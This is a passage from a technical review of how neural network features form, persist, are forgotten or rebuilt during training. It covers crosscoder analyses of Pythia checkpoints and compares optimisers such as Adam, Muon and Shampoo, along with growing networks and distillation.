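Feature i has the same strength fᵢ(x) at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction dᵢ(t) for it. As in the chat-model comparison, a direction with length close to zero suggests that the feature is absent, so changes in length indicate when the feature appears and disappears. Changes in angle show when the feature's direction rotates.

Some features were already present in the random starting weights. They weakened sharply around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. At about the same time, most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They continued to turn slowly, but at the end of training their directions still partly resembled those just after step 1,000.

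Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end appears in 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66 per cent, so many features seem to last for nearly all of the training that follows their formation. This suggests that features formed after the first 1 per cent or so of pretraining mostly persist.

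More complex features tended to appear later, though the correlation was moderate (0.31). In the larger model, features that respond to the previous word fragment appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Much of this change adds new features to the old ones.

There are also signs of replacement. Ge and colleagues measured which features help Pythia choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first. The largest contribution then shifted among three later features, which mark phrases such as "near the desk" or where they end.

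Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for such changes by comparing three checkpoints at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would harm the model's choice of verb at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the total across the three. The table gives some of these shares for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
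|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last two checkpoints are the most informative. The model's accuracy on these grammar tests passed 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, but some of the features behind it changed. The compound-noun feature stopped having an effect, while prepositions became important. This is the closest that pretraining evidence comes to showing a network rebuild the features behind an ability it keeps.

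This evidence is still weaker than the evidence from grokking. The table shows selected features, not the whole mechanism, and a feature can lose its effect on verb choice while the model continues to use it for something else. Crosscoders also identify a feature by the text it responds to, so if a model replaced one detector with another for the same text, the crosscoder could show a single feature that had changed direction. That result wouldn't show whether the new detector formed in the same units as the old one or in different units alongside it.

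A change in the model's answers may also come from its read-out, the matrix that turns the final hidden activity h into a score for each possible next token. The score for a token with read-out weights w is h·w, so a change in either h or w can change it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B's training. After "The keys to the cabinet", "is" scored higher than "are". With the same hidden activity but the read-out from the end of training, "are" scored higher.

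He and colleagues found that Pythia's read-out reorganises between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training. This period includes step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues saw most features change direction. The model may therefore be changing how it encodes information throughout the network, more than replacing individual features. In small models trained from scratch, raising the learning rate of the read-out alone shortened the delay between the hidden activity containing the necessary information and the model giving correct answers. An apparent change of mechanism early in pretraining could be a change in how the model uses features it already has.

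### Does forgetting erase a feature or disconnect it?

Catastrophic forgetting shows that gradient descent can easily destroy an old ability. Varma and colleagues treat ungrokking as a special case in which removing old examples is enough to cause forgetting, without adding new ones.

A network can forget a feature in two ways. If a hidden unit contributes vσ(w·x) to the network's output, training may change the input weights w until the unit no longer responds to the feature, which erases it. Or training may reduce the output weight v to zero, which leaves the feature in the hidden layer but stops it from affecting the output.

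As with the spare units described earlier, the gradient for the input weights is proportional to v. With the same error and input, a unit with v = 2 receives a gradient 20 times as large as one with v = 0.1. The features that contribute most are therefore the most exposed to change, and a feature that has become disconnected is partly protected. The protection may not last, because weight decay can still shrink the input weights, and in a deeper network the layers below can change.

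The result from He and colleagues shows that a model can hold information that doesn't appear in its answers. But they studied abilities that were still forming, so it is unclear how often forgotten features survive this way.

An older experiment suggests that gradient descent may change features even when the task doesn't require it. In *Crossprop*, Veeriah, Zhang and Sutton (2016) trained networks on three related tasks in a row. A target network with fixed hidden features generated the correct answers, and the researchers randomly redrew half of its output weights between tasks. A learner that already had the right features would therefore only have needed to adjust its own output weights.

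Networks trained with backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, kept changing their hidden weights substantially throughout training. The researchers compared them with networks trained with crossprop, a method that also estimates how past changes to a hidden weight influenced the output weights. With crossprop, the hidden weights moved least and the output weights moved most. The same pattern appeared when a network learned to classify handwritten digits while the researchers repeatedly shifted the labels by one. They concluded that backpropagation tends to "unlearn" and "relearn" features it could have reused.

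That is nearly the opposite of the complaint that early features are permanent, but the evidence is indirect. Veeriah and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved, which doesn't show whether the old features disappeared. Each task provided only 5,000 examples, seen once, and the learner had 500 hidden units to imitate a target with 1,000. Its features were probably still far from ideal when the task changed, so some of the movement may have improved them. Backpropagation also reached a lower final error than crossprop on the artificial tasks. Freezing the hidden layer after the first task and training only new output weights would show how much the network could have reused.

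## Do other optimisers or growing networks rebuild features more readily?

In Veeriah and colleagues' experiments, backpropagation changed a network's hidden weights much more than crossprop did on the same tasks, so how readily features change depends partly on the rule that turns errors into weight changes, as well as on step size. Other optimisers turn the same gradient into different steps, and some methods add or remove units during training. Hardly any of the studies set out to test rebuilding, so most of the evidence is indirect.

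### One gradient, three different steps

For a weight matrix W with gradient G, SGD replaces W by W − ηG. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, M for the gradient and Q for its square:

M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G

Q ← β₂Q + (1 − β₂)G²

W ← W − ηM/(√Q + ε)

The squaring, square root and division act on each weight separately, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero.)

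Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any gradient matrix splits into pairs of directions,

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each v is a direction in the layer's input, u is the matching direction in its output, and s is the strength of the pair. Muon sets every non-zero strength to 1, so its step is −η(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …). In practice it does this to a running average of the gradient, using repeated matrix multiplication as an approximation. FIRE applies the same operation to the weights themselves.

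Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its gradient is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1.515 | 1.485 |
| Output 2 | 1.485 | 1.515 |

This gradient has a strong direction, in which both inputs rise together, and a weak direction, in which one input rises as the other falls. The next table shows how far each optimiser moves along each direction, before multiplying by the step size. For simplicity, Adam and Muon have no stored averages here.

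| Optimiser | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3 | 0.03 |
| Adam | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | 1 | 1 |

Adam gives all four weights the same step, which removes the weak direction from the update. Muon moves equally far in the strong and weak directions. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes this as preventing a few "high-energy directions" from dominating the update.

Muon's equal steps could help a weakly used feature grow. Suppose a feature passes through two weights, both equal to w, and fits the data when w² = s. With very small gradient steps, w grows at a rate of (s − w²)w, which is about sw while w is small, so learning takes time proportional to 1/s. Under Muon, w grows at a constant rate, so learning takes time proportional to √s. A feature of strength 1 therefore takes four times as long to learn as one of strength 4 under gradient descent, but half as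 long under Muon.

Muon's equal steps can't help when the gradient contains no information about the better feature. In the earlier network with a background detector and a spare shape detector, every training image has x = (1, 1), so the gradient for the input weights has only one direction. Muon therefore has nothing to even out. At a perfect fit the gradient is zero, and so is Muon's step.

### Does Muon learn better features?

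In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers with each optimiser, and two GPT-2 language models (124 and 354 million parameters) with Adam and Muon. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. On average, the Muon models were the most robust to corrupted images and misspelt text. When they froze the image classifiers and trained only a new output layer on four other tasks, Muon's features matched or beat those from the other optimisers every time.

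Muon also spread activity over more directions. In a small vision transformer, the average effective rank of the layers was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. In the smaller GPT-2 model, it was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that Muon can miss structure that different parts of a task share, so learning more directions does not necessarily mean organising them better. In one test, a linear network had to translate the numbers 1 to 4 from seven input codes to seven output channels through a shared hidden layer. It was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of code and channel. With SGD, the network learned one shared representation of the numbers and so also got the other 35 combinations right, whereas with a simplified version of Muon it fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed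 on the rest.

They got a similar result with a two-layer transformer that counted around a cycle of eight numbers in jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in the new jump of −2 almost as well as in jumps of 2, but after training with Muon it did poorly on −2. In these tasks, then, Muon, the newer optimiser, produced the more fractured network, meaning one that handles related cases separately.

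Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to learning order. SGD learns strong features first and adds weaker ones later, whereas Muon learns them all at once and can miss the simpler solution. In follow-up tests, controlling the order in which the weights learned helped Muon, but changing the order of the training data did not. The contrast with SGD may also depend on batch size, since *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that the noise in small minibatches makes Muon learn features one at a time.

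Learning strong features first can be a disadvantage, because SGD tends to rely on the strongest feature even when it's a misleading shortcut. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), an image classifier trained with Muon or Adam learned the useful features much better than one trained with SGD. But which optimiser finds the better features depends on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position gave away the answer. SGD relied on the pixel less than Muon did when it was faint, and more when it was bright.

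All these comparisons start from random weights, so they show that different optimisers learn different features, but not that any of them can replace features that already work.

### The case for choosing optimisers by the solutions they find

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. A network's architecture determines which functions it can represent, and the optimiser helps determine which of those it can learn. They suggest designing optimisers to favour particular properties, such as sparse weights or resistance to forgetting.

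Their first experiments use Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changes to different weights interact. Without its running averages, Shampoo's step is

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4)

which works out as the same step as Muon's. Small networks learned three versions of a digit task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. Networks trained with Shampoo had higher average accuracy on the three tasks at the end than those trained with SGD or AdamW, mainly because they forgot less. In another experiment, networks learned the digits two at a time. With Adam they ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help, while with Shampoo they kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

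Shampoo's representations had a lower effective rank than those of the other optimisers, whereas Ruan and colleagues found higher ranks with Muon. Shampoo and Muon are closely related, so the difference probably comes from the tasks or training settings. These conflicting results also make rank a poor guide to which optimiser organises features better.

Their other example reinterprets an existing method for producing sparse networks. It multiplies the gradient for each weight θ by |θ|^β. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Large weights keep changing while small ones stay close to zero, so the network relies on fewer connections. This rule is nearly the reverse of Muon's, and it would presumably make early features harder to displace, because a new feature usually starts with small weights.

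These examples support the claim that optimisers change the kind of solution a network reaches, at least in small networks. They also show that gradient-based training can be more or less conservative. But a network that forgets less has not necessarily rebuilt its features, and Pascanu and colleagues did not test whether any optimiser could reorganise an ability the network already had. They acknowledge that changing how a model represents its weights could have the same effects as changing the optimiser.

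### Better features without a lower loss

SGD's steps get shorter as the gradient shrinks, but Muon's don't. An exact Muon step, also called a polar update, has length η√r, where η is the learning rate and r is the number of non-zero singular values in the gradient, however small they are. The weights therefore keep moving even when they are near a solution, and the network's features might keep improving.

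Akash Kumar, who was not involved in the skull paper, shows how this can happen in a simple model in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026). The loss is z₁² + 0.001z₂², and each gradient step has a fixed length of 0.3. The first coordinate, z₁, soon jumps back and forth between about 0.15 and −0.15, which keeps the loss at about 0.0225 or above. The gradient's length there is also about 0.3, so each step matches an ordinary gradient descent step with step size 1, the stability limit for z₁. But z₂ still shrinks by about 0.2 per cent per step. If it starts at 1, it falls to 0.14 after 1,000 steps, while the total loss falls by only about 4 per cent. Ordinary gradient descent with a stable step size would eventually bring the loss to zero.

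Kumar then trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate a teacher network that used only a few directions of the input. Like Zhu and colleagues, he measured which input directions most affected the output. In all 33 configurations, the loss rose and fell on alternate steps for thousands of steps. During this period, the network's main directions were either already aligned with the teacher's or still moving towards them. In some configurations, the average loss was flat or rising. In three configurations with many teacher directions, however, the network failed to recover the weakest one.

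The learned directions were useful even though the loss didn't reflect this. In the six clearest cases, the loss fell to between a fifth and an eleventh of its previous value after Kumar removed the activity outside the network's own main directions and fitted new output weights.

The effect depends on unusual training conditions. Kumar used the whole dataset and an exact polar update at every step, with no momentum and a step size near the stability limit, and he kept the output weights fixed. In deep networks, the loss stayed nearly flat when he froze the layers after the first. When he trained those layers with small steps, the loss stayed nearly flat in one set of runs. In another set, it fell by 8 to 14 per cent while the first layer's features continued to improve. Momentum and Muon's usual approximation disrupted the effect in deep networks, and his results for transformers and convolutional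 networks are limited.

He also proves a version of the result for an infinitely wide ReLU network with small, fixed output weights and many more inputs than teacher directions. The network's main directions match the teacher's exactly while the loss is still within 1 per cent of its starting value, and it drops only later.

A flat loss therefore doesn't show that features have stopped changing. But Kumar's networks were replacing random or partly trained features while their loss was still high, whereas better organisation may not improve the predictions of a fractured network that already fits its data. Polar updates would keep changing such a network if any gradient remained, but they wouldn't direct those changes towards better organisation.

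### How direct is the path?

Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, measures how indirect a representation's path is during training by dividing the total distance it travels by the distance between its start and end. A ratio of 1 means a direct path, while a representation that travels 3 units and ends up 1 unit away has a ratio of 3. The paper calculates distance by comparing how activity varies across a layer's units at successive checkpoints.

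She also tests an optimiser, representation natural gradient, that tries to avoid unnecessary changes to the representation. The gradient step penalises the squared length of a weight change Δ. This optimiser instead penalises

Δᵀ(R + λI)Δ

where R measures how strongly each weight change alters the representation, and λ adds a small penalty on every change. The resulting step is −γ(R + λI)⁻¹g, where γ is the step size.

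Krishnagopal compared four optimisers on a tiny network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Training could change the weights along only 24 random directions and stopped at 72 per cent validation accuracy.

| Optimiser | Path ratio | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Representation natural gradient | 1.90 | 66 |
| Output natural gradient, which penalises changes in the predictions | 1.99 | 32 |
| SGD | 2.08 | 62 |
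| Adam | 2.66 | 47 |

Adam's path was clearly the least direct. The difference between the two natural-gradient methods was too small to be reliable in this test. In a second test with equal limits on step length, the representation method had a clear advantage.

In a separate experiment with 120 runs, less direct paths predicted greater sensitivity to small random changes in the weights and more change in the representation over 30 further passes through the data. The distance between start and end predicted neither. However, the runs differed in random seed and task, not optimiser, so they don't show that natural gradient produces more stable features than Adam.

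It is also unclear whether a direct or an indirect path is better for rebuilding. A network that builds a poor feature and later replaces it must take an indirect path, and an optimiser that penalises changes to the representation might prevent the replacement. Measuring the distance doesn't resolve this, because the distance also grows when two units gradually swap roles, which gives the network no new features.

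### What Adam remembers

Two networks with similar accuracy can respond differently to new training because of what the optimiser has stored. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) trained small networks to compress two noisy signals into two numbers and then reconstruct both. All the networks learned to favour one signal. For one group, that signal was always the clearer one. The other group had a larger penalty for errors on it, but which signal was clearer changed from batch to batch.

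The researchers then trained both groups on the other signal for ten steps. The error on that signal fell from 0.81 to 0.57 in the first group, but only from 0.82 to 0.70 in the second. The first group also lost more accuracy on the old signal.

When the researchers swapped Adam's averages of squared gradients, Q, between the groups, the second group adapted further. Swapping the ordinary averages, M, had little effect. Resetting Adam almost removed the difference over the first ten steps.

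This is partly because gradients cancel. If one signal contributes a gradient of 1 to a weight and the other contributes −0.9, the combined gradient is 0.1. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, which would settle near 0.01 in this case and near 1 without the opposing signal. Because Adam divides each step by the square root of this average, the same new gradient then produces a step about ten times as large. Cancellation was much stronger in the first group, so it began the new training with larger steps. The pattern of stored values across the weights also mattered, even after the researchers matched the overall scale of those values.

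So a network that seems resistant to change may have features that are easy to change but an optimiser taking small steps. This effect is probably temporary, since the two groups had almost the same relative accuracy on the two signals after 500 steps. It can't explain the persistent differences between Mutlu's networks, because he cleared the optimiser's momentum before the shared training. Takahashi and colleagues used very small networks and mostly artificial signals, and they measured accuracy, not which features the networks replaced.

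### Adding and removing units during training

A network could also build new features in new units. Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, add a rule that makes units divide or die while gradient descent trains the weights. Each layer receives a fixed budget. Starting from the output, every unit passes its share to the units below in proportion to how much it uses each one, measured by the lower unit's average activity times the size of the connecting weight. If a unit has a share of 2 and this measure is 3 for one lower unit and 1 for another, it passes them 1.5 and 0.5.

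Every 100 steps, the method removes established units whose smoothed share is below 0.05 and splits some of those above 1.5. The new unit's incoming weights mix its parent's with random ones. If it inherits nothing, it starts with random incoming weights and an output weight of zero, like the spare unit in the earlier two-layer construction. The zero output weight lets it develop without immediately changing the network's outputs.

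Jin and Li tested this on a network with three hidden layers of 300 units. They pretrained it on five kinds of small images, then switched to a stream of tasks made up mostly of digits and letters. With Adam and a budget of 100, the network reached 95.1 per cent accuracy on the common images, against 93.9 per cent for the ordinary network, and used 60 per cent of the computation. Removing and dividing the same number of units at random gave no such gain.

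By the end, the method had replaced about 70 per cent of the pretrained units that had mattered for the common images. The network had kept an ability after losing most of the units that originally supported it, which is closer to rebuilding than anything in the optimiser comparisons. But the new units inherited half of their starting weights from existing ones, so they may have carried the same features. Jin and Li suspect that this inheritance is why the network stayed accurate, though they did not check whether the features had changed.

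Inheriting nothing worked best when each new task scrambled the pixels. With Adam, a growing network's accuracy rose from 94.0 to 95.2 per cent over 800 such tasks, while that of ordinary networks of similar size fell to about 91 per cent.

The gains were smaller with SGD, possibly because Adam had left more than 90 per cent of the units in two layers of the ordinary network inactive, so there was more room for improvement. On the stream of digits and letters, a growing network trained with SGD and a budget of 50 matched the ordinary network on common images using 31 per cent of the computation, but did 5 percentage points worse on rare ones. All the experiments used small, fully connected networks and simple greyscale images.

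Like continual backpropagation, the growth rule has the weakness of favouring units that other units use, however badly organised their features are. Division can also add to the duplication in a fractured network. Under SGD on another stream of tasks, around 40 per cent of the established units in two layers were near-duplicates when new units copied their parents completely. Giving each new unit two parents reduced this to 9 per cent or less.

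### Starting again with a fresh network

Distillation replaces the whole network. One trains a new network, the student, from random weights to reproduce the outputs of the old one, the teacher. For numerical outputs, the loss can be the average of

‖f_student(x) − f_teacher(x)‖²

over a chosen set of inputs x. The student can have any architecture and doesn't need the original labels. None of the teacher's features survive in its weights, so it has nothing to dismantle.

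Distillation can remove a shortcut that survives fine-tuning on clean images, such as the background detector in the earlier example. A student that starts with very small weights and sees only clean images receives no gradient for the background, so its background weights stay small. For the same reason, the student may also fail to learn useful abilities that the chosen inputs don't exercise.

Training a new network from scratch doesn't guarantee better organisation. The skull experiment was in effect distillation with the bred network as the teacher, and the student's features were fractured even though the teacher's were orderly. Matching the teacher's outputs doesn't transfer its organisation, so something else has to lead the student to a better one.

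The methods differ in how much of the old network they put at risk.

| Method | What it keeps | What it discards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to Muon | All current weights at first | Whatever later steps overwrite | Extra matrix multiplications at each step |
| Representation natural gradient | As much of the representation as the loss allows | Little, by design | Measuring how weight changes affect the representation, tried in at most 48 directions |
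| Growth Path | The units that other units use most | Little-used units, and many useful ones | About 1.2 times the time per step of an ordinary network with as many active units |
| Distillation | The teacher's answers on the chosen inputs | All its weights and features | A new training run, plus running the teacher |

Nobody seems to have tested whether switching optimisers or adding units can reorganise a fractured network that already works. The closest experiment is still Do and colleagues' pruning of the skull network, which only removed units. A direct comparison could train copies of that network with SGD, Adam, Muon and a growth rule, all under the same pressure towards regular maps. Training the same architecture from a fresh initialisation under that pressure would show whether the old weights help or hinder.
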